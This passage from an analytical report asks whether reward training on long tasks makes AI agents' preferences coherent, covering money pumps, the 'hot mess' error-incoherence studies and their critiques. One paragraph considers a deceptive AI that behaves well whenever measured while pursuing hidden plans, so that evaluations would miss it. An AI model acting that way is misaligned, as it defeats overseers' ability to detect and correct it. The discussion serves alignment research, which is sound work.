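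The person may still end up with the billion dollars if they can recognize a good next step, even one they couldn't have come up with. The AI's best way to get its immediate reward is then to suggest steps that really do lead to the money. Carlsmith says it may be best to think of this AI as a succession of agents, each concerned with a very short period, rather than as one agent that persists over time. It doesn't care about next year, so it has no reason to gain power to use then.

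Carlsmith concedes that people may be unable to check the steps of the hardest tasks, and that they may not have enough control over training to produce an AI that cares only about short-term reward. He also grants that someone could fairly easily turn such an AI into a dangerous long-term optimizer, and that developers might find it more effective to train for the long-term result directly. He gives these worries less weight than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but he thinks people might well train AIs with long-term goals anyway.

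Carlsmith's example depends on someone scoring each step. An outcome reward comes only at the end, so the agent has to learn to act now for a later result. Carlsmith argues that success at a long task is not enough to show that an AI has a long-term goal, but he also thinks that training on long episodes makes goals that reach beyond the episode more likely.

### Turner's prediction

In 2023 Turner asked Soares for falsifiable predictions and offered his own. He predicted that AIs would do tasks such as writing books with foreshadowing without having "general, cross-situational goal-directedness". He gave a 70% chance that by December 1, 2025, AIs could write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with a random novel from a typical American bookstore. If they could, he was 85% confident that AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Together, these estimates imply about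 a 60% chance that both would be true.

The date has passed, but it is hard to say how accurate the prediction was. *AutoFiction* (2026), a project that publishes AI-written books and collects readers' comments on them, had 41 books when its developers described it. Early readers found interesting concepts and descriptions, but said that the novels often lacked long-range coherence, repeated ideas and had weak dialogue. These comments are some evidence against the claim about novels, but they aren't conclusive because the project wasn't a blind comparison with bookstore novels.

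Novels may not be a good test of Soares's argument. Christiano pointed out that an author can produce foreshadowing by deciding what will happen and then writing in the hints. Writing a novel also involves few unexpected obstacles, which Soares thinks are what make wanting necessary. Long software projects, where tests fail for reasons nobody foresaw, are closer to what he had in mind.

A bigger problem with the second half of the prediction is that nobody agreed on how to measure whether an AI is tool-like. Turner said he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept, and suggested polling alignment researchers. Another commenter thought this was almost the whole disagreement, and that a good definition would need substantial scientific progress. A third proposed that an AI is tool-like if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning that what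 it tries to do always depends on what someone has asked for.

Following that last proposal, Turner's view would now gain support if agents that can finish day-long tasks dropped each goal when the task ended and showed no common preference across unrelated jobs where the instructions left them a choice. Evidence against his view would be an agent that kept favouring some outcome nobody had asked for, in many unrelated jobs, even when this made its assigned work worse. That evidence would be stronger if this happened more in models that can handle longer tasks.

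Turner later qualified his view. In an essay on his website, he says that goals extending beyond the immediate future are "reasonably likely" when developers train systems to be autonomous and agentic. He still expects scaffolds and similar methods to supply much of future agents' autonomy.

### Values as heuristics triggered by context

An assigned goal doesn't determine everything an agent does. Someone who asks an agent to prepare a sales demonstration rarely says how many dollars a minute of waiting is worth, so the agent has to get that trade-off from somewhere else. It may come from habits that training has reinforced in similar situations.

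*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a pseudonymous essay (DragonGod, 2023), defends a general version of this. It draws on shard theory, an account of how values form that Turner developed with the researcher Quintin Pope. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if it always picks the action with the highest expected value according to one fixed utility function, and doubts that learning produces such systems. In DragonGod's view, values are "contextual influences on decision making", which reinforcement strengthens or weakens, and an intelligent system mostly thinks in ways that went along with success in the past.

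Like Soares, DragonGod points out that evolution left people with many separate wants instead of the single aim of reproducing. The essay extends this to other mammals and treats it as evidence against fixed goals. The argument relies on an analogy between evolution and machine learning that may not hold, and DragonGod calls it low-confidence speculation.

This view explains the coding assistant's behaviour neatly. Suppose that buying extra computing power usually raised its score in jobs with a deadline, and that saving money usually raised its score in accounting jobs. Training would strengthen the habit of buying computing power when there was a deadline and the habit of saving money in accounting jobs. Since the algorithm never compares an attempt at one job with an attempt at the other, nothing described so far would make the two habits consistent. They would conflict only in a job that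 triggered both, such as an accounting job with a deadline.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* quotes Turner on such conflicts. He says someone who likes both dogs and diamonds may find utility useful as a measuring stick, because it helps them avoid wasting resources they could have spent on more of either. But he doesn't think this gives them a single utility function that they use in every context.

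There is a little evidence of context-triggered habits in AI agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moves around a grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it reliably collected the key first. The key still systematically influenced the agent's behavior when the researchers removed the door, or when they offered two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. We would expect this if keys triggered a habit that had usually been helpful. The evidence isn't conclusive, because picking up a key could also be a reasonable precaution when doing so has no downside.

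One commenter replying to DragonGod accepts most of this picture but denies that it rules out goals. Goal-directedness may consist of many contextual influences on behaviour, and an agent becomes more coherent as these interfere with each other less. Agents would tend to resolve the conflicts they notice, at least when they care a lot about what is at stake. But they wouldn't want to turn themselves into utility maximizers, because they would have to give up some of what they currently value. DragonGod liked this reply but wasn't sure that such agents should be called goal-directed.

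Another commenter objected that agents like this could build utility maximizers without changing themselves, much as people are now building new kinds of AI. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated mind directly, and that the search processes people rely on don't produce utility maximizers. The commenter replied that they might learn how within a few years. What agents might choose to build matters for the long-run future of AI, but it is a separate question from what task reward turns them into.

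Another commenter expects reinforcement learning to make a model's aims narrower and sharper than plain text prediction does, but adds that it may not make the model any better at avoiding "stepping on its own toes". If so, training could make an agent more single-minded within each job but no more consistent between jobs.

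## The view that more capable systems become less coherent

The first two views differ on whether agents carry goals from one task to the next, but both predict that more capable agents will pursue at least their current goal more steadily. A third view, which the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) calls the hot mess theory of intelligence, holds that smarter agents tend to behave less coherently.

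He disputes the assumption that a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent", or far more coherent than any person or institution. People are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and sabotage themselves all the time. When a language model does something unexpected, he says, it has usually done something poorly thought out that might have gone differently with another wording or random seed, and it is almost never pursuing some other clear goal. He also argues that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a severe constraint, which should get harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

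He doesn't think reward training changes this. People mostly use models in situations where the training objective no longer applies. Even during training, reinforcement learning often lacks a fixed objective, because the model learns from attempts by earlier versions of itself and alongside other models, such as a critic, that are also changing.

If he is right, advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to take over the world in pursuit of the wrong goal. The problem would also be easier to notice, because an incoherent system misbehaves at every stage of development.

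### The survey

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who all had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them wrote lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both wrote a list and ranked entries.) He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each person.

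He told the first group to judge each entity's capability and ignore how well the entity uses it. He asked the second group one question, phrased three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

For living creatures, for organizations and for machine learning models, the smarter the first group thought something was, the less coherent the second group tended to think it was. At the same level of intelligence, raters considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures.

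This is weak evidence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have been interpreting the word differently. He also suggests that smart behaviour might look incoherent because we don't understand it. For example, crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but we can explain less of what a crow does.

Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, as he titled the post, thought raters had confused coherence with simplicity. One pointed out that an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water won't pull the lever when it is thirsty. It seems coherent only because it is easy to describe. The same commenter suspected a selection effect among the organizations. Suppose a company becomes well known only if it is either very clever or very well run. A list of well-known companies then leaves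 out those that are neither, so the two qualities will look negatively related even if they are unrelated among companies in general. (Direct evidence on organizations comes later, with long-lived people and firms.)

Others objected that incoherence would not make a powerful system safe. People may be less coherent than amoebas, but they kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. Sohl-Dickstein partly anticipated this objection. He says an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability times the fraction of that capability it applies coherently, so an agent whose capability grows tenfold while the fraction halves becomes five times as effective. Another commenter argued that training selects for effectiveness in this sense, because clever but scattered agents will lose out in the marketplace and possibly in training. That seems right for any task the agent is scored on, but the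 argument applies only to coherence that improves the score.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced the ratings with measurements. The team did the research in summer 2025, so its "frontier" models are Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. It also tested Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. All of these models are now well behind the best systems.

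The researchers give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer. Variance is how widely individual attempts scatter around that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error incoherence = (variance, summed over all tasks) / (error, summed over all tasks)

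It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if none of its mistakes are systematic.

Suppose the coding assistant tries to repair a program many times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If 90% of attempts pass, the average score is 0.9, or 0.1 below the target of 1. Bias² is then 0.1² = 0.01, variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the error is 0.10, so error incoherence is 0.9. If only 10% of attempts pass, bias² is 0.81, variance is still 0.09, and error incoherence is 0.1.

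For a single test of this kind, error incoherence equals the pass rate. With many equally weighted tests, it equals the chance that the same model would pass on another attempt at a test where it failed, with the failure picked at random from all its failures.

### Longer reasoning

The tasks included GPQA (hard science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (software repair) and safety questions, such as how a model feels about being disconnected. Across all of these, Hägele and colleagues found that error incoherence rose as models reasoned more or took more actions. They consider this their most robust finding.

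Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were substantially more incoherent. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions.

A critic on the forum LessWrong accepted the correlation but suggested that it may reflect the question rather than the model. A short argument may lead plausibly to only one wrong answer, while a long one can lead to several. Suppose short and long attempts are both right 60% of the time, but when wrong, the short ones always give answer B, while the long ones give B, C and D equally often. Using squared error over the four options, error incoherence is 0.60 for the short attempts and 0.73 for the long ones.

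Another of the team's results suggests that longer reasoning does not itself make errors less consistent. When the researchers set models to reason for longer, accuracy improved, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps unusually long reasoning on a question is often a sign that the model has become confused.

Averaging several attempts also helped. In theory, averaging *E* independent attempts divides the variance by *E*, and the variance of o4-mini's answers on GPQA fell at about that rate. But an agent can't use averaging to undo an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

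### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3, another open family, behaved similarly, but Llama 3's errors on hard MMLU questions did not become less consistent with larger models. Overall, reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

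The team also trained small models from scratch, ranging from 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The training data came from an algorithm that takes fixed-length downhill steps towards the minimum of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. Each model learned to predict the next step from the current position, then took 2,048 steps on its own from many starting points. Larger models ended up closer to the minimum, but bias shrank faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

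This is weak evidence about the effects of reward. The models learned by copying individual steps, and training didn't penalize them for ending up in the wrong place, as an outcome reward would. The models also always chose their most likely output, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the paper emphasizes its results selectively, since error incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the size comparisons. It adds that the smallest models in the downhill experiment missed because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else, so their bias is a poor proxy for a wrong goal. In his replies, Sohl-Dickstein said the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings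 show a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error incoherence. One of those two is the 2023 survey, which shouldn't count for much. He said his own takeaway was that the relationship is complex and that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, a weaker claim that the evidence supports.

The way the team scored multiple-choice answers can also make a model look more incoherent simply because its most common answer has changed from wrong to right. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) ran the released code on invented data. A model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine gets an error incoherence of about 1, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. This happens because the scoring counts practically all of a model's error on a question as variance whenever its most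 common answer is right.

Even without the quirk, variance can make up a larger share of a model's error while the total amount of variance falls. Suppose one model fails half the time and 40% of its error is variance, while a better model fails 5% of the time and 80% of its error is variance. The better model is twice as "incoherent" by this measure, but its error from variance is 4 percentage points, compared with 20 for the weaker model.

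### Whether the measure concerns goals

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* mainly objects that the “Hot Mess” paper conflates error incoherence with incoherence in the ordinary sense, though the two have little to do with each other. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by the paper's measure. A model with tiny bias and somewhat larger variance is highly incoherent by the same measure, but that doesn't show that it won't pursue goals we dislike. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is to randomize, so a perfect player could look incoherent.

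One of the researchers conceded part of this. He said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that the team had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. He also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The team later revised the wording of *The Hot Mess of AI*, which now says "error-incoherence" where the conference abstract said "incoherence".

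Sohl-Dickstein defended more of the original argument. He thinks we would be much better off with a model that has small bias and larger variance, because any unwanted goal it pursued would differ between copies and change over time. He makes an exception for goals that developers train in by mistake, which would show up as bias. For the same reason, Hägele and colleagues say their results make it relatively more important to study badly specified rewards.

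The critic also said that the paper assumes away AIs that pretend to be well behaved while pursuing their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such an AI would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would be mostly bias. This is true once the AI acts on its plans. But if it behaves well whenever anyone is measuring, the measurements will include only its ordinary mistakes, which could look as random as an honest model's.

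Sohl-Dickstein says that in training, developers work hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. That may not hold for GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. The model gets a clear signal from a task when results are mixed but learns nothing when every attempt gets the same low score, so if anything, GRPO should remove inconsistent failures more readily than consistent ones.

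### Newer models

Two later studies measured consistency in more recent systems, though neither used error incoherence as its measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture, and ran each question six times. On average, about half of a model's shortfall on the strictest reliability score came from questions it always got wrong, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right.

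A rough comparison of their averages shows no steady trend in how consistent errors are as models become more reliable. Once one attempt at a question has failed, the chance that three more attempts would all fail is about 95% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, and 52% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the least reliable. But it is nearly the same for GPT-6.2 Sol, which came second (59%), and GPT-6 Luna, which came second to last (58%), and Astra's figure is based on very few failures. These questions also need only a single reply, so they provide little evidence about long tasks.

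In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents using 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. They ran each customer service and general research task five times. A model scores 1 for outcome consistency on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency improved little over that period, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

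This fits the hot mess theory better than the results on easy questions do. However, the link with difficulty was less uniform than in the earlier study. On the research tasks, some models became less consistent as tasks got harder and others became more consistent. (A model that always fails the hardest tasks counts as consistent here.)

### Which kind of coherence the study bears on

An agent can have no error incoherence and still have cyclic preferences. Suppose the coding assistant faces each of its three hosting choices 30 times and makes the same circular picks every time. At least one of these picks must conflict with the company's ranking, whatever that ranking is, so the assistant makes errors. But the errors never vary, so its error incoherence is 0.

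An assistant can also have coherent preferences but incoherent errors. For example, an assistant might have one ranking of the set-ups in every job and trade off minutes and dollars at one rate, but misread the price list at random in a tenth of its attempts. If it makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, its error incoherence is 0.9 by the squared-error method used for the software tests. Its preferences could still satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

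The study therefore provides almost no evidence about cross-task preference coherence or expected-utility structure. To test those, researchers would have to compare a model's choices in different tasks, whereas error incoherence is measured by comparing attempts at the same task. The study also provides only weak evidence about within-task consistency, because it scores the result of an attempt and not whether the steps undid one another.

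The study is most relevant to plan persistence. An agent that loses track of its plan at a different point in each attempt will produce scattered failures, and more of them as tasks get longer. But scattered failures can have other causes, such as a misread file or an unlucky guess, and an agent that gives up at the same obstacle every time will fail consistently. Measuring persistence directly requires following an agent through a task and checking whether it drifts from its goal, as later experiments do. The study also compares models of different sizes and tasks of different lengths, not models before and after training on long tasks, so it can't show whether such training makes agents more or less persistent.

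## What a task's reward can and cannot penalize

If training removed every losing loop from an agent's trades, the agent would be left with a single list of prices. But training can only remove loops that lower a score, and each score covers one episode. It therefore helps to work out what the best possible agent would look like under this kind of training. (Real models never quite reach the best policy, and they carry habits into situations where no reward ever judged them, which a later section covers.)

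### The best policy, task by task

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action for anything it might have seen so far. Suppose task *k* comes up with frequency p_k, and R_k is the total reward for one episode of it. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

J(π) = Σ p_k E[R_k | π, k]

The sum runs over all tasks, and E[R_k | π, k] is the average reward that policy π earns on task *k*.

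We now assume that the agent can tell which task it is in, as it usually can from the instructions. We also assume that episodes are independent, so nothing the agent does in one changes the start or score of another. Finally, we assume that the model has enough capacity that learning to do one task in a certain way never limits how it can do the others.

If the agent can tell its tasks apart, its policy amounts to a list of separate policies, π₁ for task 1, π₂ for task 2 and so on. Because episodes are independent, the reward on task *k* depends only on π_k. And because capacity is ample, any combination of entries is possible. So:

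max J(π) = Σ p_k max E[R_k | π_k]

No policy can do better than this, since every term is already as large as it can be. An agent reaches this total by using the best policy for each task. How often each task comes up affects the total but not which policy is best, as long as every task comes up sometimes.

The scale of a task's rewards also doesn't affect which policy is best. If developers tripled every score in task 1, even GRPO's updates would stay the same, because the algorithm divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. So training doesn't set how much success at one task is worth relative to success at another. If someone asked the trained coding assistant whether it would rather see the sales demonstration or the accounting job succeed, no reward would have favoured either answer.

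Reward can even favour inconsistency. Suppose both jobs subtract a point for each dollar spent, but the demonstration job also subtracts 5 points for each minute of delay, while the accounting job subtracts only 0.1. The best policy is then that of the assistant from the start of this report, which pays up to $5 to save a minute in the demonstration job and up to 10 cents in the accounting job. An assistant that valued a minute at $1 in both jobs would lose a point by refusing to pay $4 to save a minute in the demonstration job, and 0.4 points by paying 50 cents to save one in the accounting job. Training would therefore push it away from valuing a minute the same in both jobs.

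The same goes for the assistant's circular preferences. One job might offer only Express or Budget and reward speed, another might offer Budget or Secure and reward low cost, and a third might offer Secure or Express and reward security. The assistant earns the highest reward by choosing Express over Budget, Budget over Secure, and Secure over Express. No episode contains the full cycle of trades that would make these preferences a disadvantage.

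Trained agents can still be coherent. If the developers price a minute at $1 in both jobs, the best policy will use that price in both. The consistency then comes from the people who wrote the scores. AI Impacts similarly suggests that outsiders who reshape an agent may have no motive to make it coherent beyond wanting its preferences to match their own.

### The fruit loop in one episode and in three

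In Yudkowsky's trading loop, an agent trades five apples for an item, the item for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples. Suppose the whole loop happens in one episode, where the agent starts with five apples and its reward is the number of apples it has at the end. An agent that does nothing scores 5 and an agent that makes all three trades scores 4, so the reward discourages at least one of the trades.

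Now suppose the developers make each trade a separate task. In the first, the agent starts with five apples and gets a point for acquiring the item. In the second, it starts with the item and gets a point for exchanging it for oranges. In the third, it starts with two oranges and gets a point for exchanging them for apples. An agent that makes all three trades scores 3 out of 3, and it loses a point for each trade it refuses. Reward now strengthens the same choices it discouraged before. The reward never reflects the lost apple, because the environment resets after each episode and the agent always starts the first task with five apples.

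The loop goes unpenalized partly because of the resets and partly because the tasks don't share prices. If all three scored the agent's final holdings at 1 point per apple, 2 per orange and 4 for the item, the first trade would swap 5 points' worth of goods for 4 within its own episode. So developers can penalize a loop spread over several episodes by using the same prices in each, but they have to supply those prices.

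*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a 2024 post by the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, shows more generally why it matters where the reward falls. In their model, every action has a known result, and only the final state has any value. They prove that some policies can't be best for any set of values, unless all final states are worth the same. For example, suppose the assistant can change hosts at every step but always stays with the one it started on. If Express is worth more than Budget, the assistant loses points whenever it starts on Budget. The same holds for any two hosts of unequal value, so if the final host affects the score, the assistant loses points from at least one starting host.

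If rewards can arrive at every step and take any value, every policy is optimal for some set of rewards. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence arguments have force when an agent is working mainly towards results far in the future. A long episode with a single outcome reward is close to their model, while a string of short episodes, each with its own score, is closer to having unrestricted rewards at every step. This seems a good reason to expect longer episodes to select for more consistency among the choices within them. However, the model assumes that the agent always knows the current state of the world, and Wentworth and Lorell say that dropping this assumption "completely destroys the proof". The assumption doesn't hold for an agent at a command line, which sees only part of what its commands have done.

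### Pass-or-fail scores

Even within one episode, an outcome reward penalizes only behavior that lowers the outcome's score. Suppose an agent can take £99 for sure or a 10% chance of £100, otherwise getting nothing. It scores 1 if it ends up with at least £100 and 0 if it doesn't. Taking the £99 always fails, so the gamble is better, even though it pays only £10 on average. If the target is £50 instead, taking the £99 always succeeds and the gamble still succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should take the £99.

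No single utility function *u* over money fits both choices. They would require:

- with the £100 target, 0.1*u*(£100) + 0.9*u*(£0) > *u*(£99)
- with the £50 target, *u*(£99) > 0.1*u*(£100) + 0.9*u*(£0)

These contradict each other for any *u*. But the choices are consistent if success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, because the expected utilities are then 0.1 against 0 with the higher target and 1 against 0.1 with the lower one.

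Whoever owns the money bears the cost. If the two tasks come up equally often, the agent earns £54.50 on average when it could have earned £99 every time. Rewarding the agent for each pound instead of for reaching the target would fix this.

Training for average score selects for expected-utility structure in a narrow sense. Within a task, the best policy ranks gambles by their average score, as an expected-utility maximizer would if its utility function were the score. We could extend this to every task by saying that the agent always maximizes success at its current task. But we could infer almost nothing from that about how it will treat money or time, because what counts as success changes with the instructions.

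Pass-or-fail scores also produce many ties. If the hidden tests check only whether the program works, an assistant that pays $60 to switch through all three hosts and back to the first, then finishes the job, gets the same score as one that never switched. The reward therefore doesn't penalize this switching, even though it clearly violates within-task consistency.

### Keeping a plan instead of fixing the preferences

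When a loss does lower the score, the agent can learn to avoid it without acquiring coherent preferences. One way is resolute choice, which means following a plan the agent has adopted even where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

In the earlier example, a hosting firm asks for $20 to leave the program on Express. If the assistant refuses, the firm offers free switches, first to Budget and then to Secure. Reasoning backwards led the assistant to pay. A resolute assistant could instead decide at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to that even at the last one, when it would rather have Secure. It would then keep Express for free, although its preferences would still be circular.

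In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson examines six accounts of how resolute choice might work and finds all of them implausible as replies to money pumps. If the agent follows its plan against its current preferences, he says, it is acting irrationally. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, its original preferences still look irrational, since it had to give them up to escape the money pump. The plan might instead make the agent unable to deviate, but people can normally break their plans. If the agent follows the plan because it cares about sticking to its plans, Gustafsson asks why it would care once its reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply.

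These may be good objections to resolute choice as a theory of rationality, but training reinforces whatever scores well. If the score includes money spent, the assistant that refuses all three offers does $20 better than the one that pays, and reward will reinforce whatever led it to refuse. Long tasks already reward plan persistence, and an agent that makes a sensible plan and keeps to it is hard to money-pump for the rest of the job. So reward for plan persistence might reduce the pressure on the agent to make its preferences coherent. Some pressure would remain, because an agent also has to drop plans that have stopped making sense, and its underlying preferences matter again when it does.

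### Incomplete preferences

Preferences can also be incomplete without exposing the agent to losses. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth describes an agent that won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. It will trade plain cheese for either, and either for a pizza with both. Nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades, but no utility function over toppings describes it, because it neither prefers one of pepperoni and mushroom to the other nor treats them as equally good.

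Wentworth suggests thinking of this agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. One member wants only pepperoni and the other wants only mushrooms, so one of them vetoes any swap between the two. He argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles, though some preferences need more members than others. He also applies the idea to financial markets. The trades a market will make depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on past trades, so two markets with the same prices can behave differently.

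An agent that is willing to swap options when it has no preference between them is at more risk. Suppose the coding assistant has a preferential gap between a fast program and a readable one. It might exchange the fast program for the readable one, and then exchange that for a slightly slower version of the fast one. Neither exchange goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a worse program than it started with. To prevent this, Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The assistant can still accept the readable program, but then it has to keep it. Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

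Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result. The agent compares whole plans and, among those it currently finds acceptable, avoids any that were previously worse than another of them. Petersen shows that such an agent neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, and that with suitable planning this also holds under uncertainty. *Let's look for coherence theorems* disputes the broader claim that every strategy other than maximizing expected utility is worse than some alternative, and offers a proof that this claim is false in general.

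By then Wentworth had changed his mind, persuaded by Soares. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with Lorell, argues that agents with incomplete preferences gain by completing them. The two of them have to share a pizza, and each can veto a change. They value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

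Wentworth vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they would gain from making the two changes equally often.

They can do this by signing a randomized contract. Suppose they expect 10 chances to change mushroom to anchovy and, on separate occasions, 20 chances to change anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth gives up his veto over the first change, and Lorell gives up his over the second with probability one half. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and 10 mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni. Whether or not Lorell keeps his veto, the pair's preferences are more complete than before.

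This works best against agents that judge each trade on its own. An agent that used Petersen's rule and foresaw both offers would accept at least the first. It might then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, since it doesn't rank one above the other, but it wouldn't keep mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, so it wouldn't need a contract to avoid that loss. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their pizza-eaters are oddly short-sighted when they trade but not when they sign a contract. They say this would still make sense if a designer, evolution or the training algorithm set the preferences beforehand.

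A trained model is in that situation, so their argument is relevant here. But training would complete the preferences only if doing so raised the score. If one episode offers the change from mushroom to anchovy, another offers the change from anchovy to pepperoni, and everything resets in between, no mushroom pizza becomes a pepperoni one, so giving up the vetoes would not raise the score.

Within an episode, scores affect preferential gaps more directly. A score is a number, so for any two outcomes, either one scores higher or they tie. If a slightly faster program earns more points than the readable one, an assistant that picks between them at random will lose points until training closes the gap. If both programs get the same score for passing, the gap can remain. Training never compares the scores of outcomes that belong to different tasks.

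Petersen also considers whether an agent's choices might gradually complete its preferences anyway, and derives limits on how far this can go. For instance, it doesn't happen at all if no new options appear. One commenter thinks that Petersen's rule just "frontloads" the process, because the agent in effect commits itself at the start. Petersen answers this objection in the post with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but it could have set off towards either.

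### What long goals do require

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that competence at multi-step goals requires an accurate predictive model of the environment.

Suppose an agent can fully observe its environment, which has a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent receives goals made up of subgoals, such as "reach this state, then take that action", and a goal may offer a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, on every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance.

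Let *P* be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that someone who can see only how the agent acts when given different goals can work out an estimate of *P* with an error of at most:

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a command works 90% of the time and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth up to 101, the estimate will be within about 4.5 percentage points of the true rate. With the same failure rate at a depth of 10,001, it will be within half a point. The bound also tightens with depth for agents that fail often, so even an agent that usually fails at very deep goals must have learned a lot about its environment.

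The proof uses either-or goals to extract this information. For example, the agent must choose at the start whether to aim for the command working more than 80 times out of 100 or at most 80 times. Its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely. Repeating this with other thresholds shows roughly where its choice flips, and therefore how often the command works.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only needs to achieve goals with its very next action can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities, so the requirement comes from having several steps. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can't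 fully see and to less general agents.

The theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. It doesn't assume that the agent has coherent preferences. Richens and colleagues contrast it with theorems that derive a utility function and beliefs from axioms of rationality. Those theorems can assign both to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem requires only competence, and the agent is given its goal from outside. The proof relies on the agent pursuing whichever of two incompatible goals it is asked to pursue. Such an agent would pass Christiano's change-of-goal test by definition.

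This suggests that long tasks select much more strongly for shared beliefs than for shared preferences, because two accurate models of the same world have to agree, while the rewards for two jobs can differ.

### When reward does reach across tasks

The task-by-task result depends on its assumptions, and each of them fails to some extent in practice.

Sometimes an agent can't tell which task it is in. In the earlier choice between £99 and the gamble, suppose the agent never learns whether the target is £100 or £50. If the chance of the higher target is *q*, taking the £99 succeeds with probability 1 − *q*, and the gamble succeeds with probability 0.1 either way. The agent should therefore take the £99 unless *q* is above 0.9. It then behaves as if it had a single utility function over money, in which the utility of an amount is the probability that it meets the target: 0 for nothing, 1 −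 *q* for £99 and 1 for £100. So hiding a task's details can make the best policy more coherent, while stating them in the instructions lets the agent's behavior vary more between tasks.

A shared budget also links tasks. Yudkowsky's introduction, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), describes a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as he can. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, while a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. If he pays for the transplant but not the machine, buying the machine instead would save two more lives and leave him $900,000. If no such improvement is available, his choices must fit a single price for a life, except in cases where an option is too large for what remains of the budget. He doesn't need to have that price in mind or care about money.

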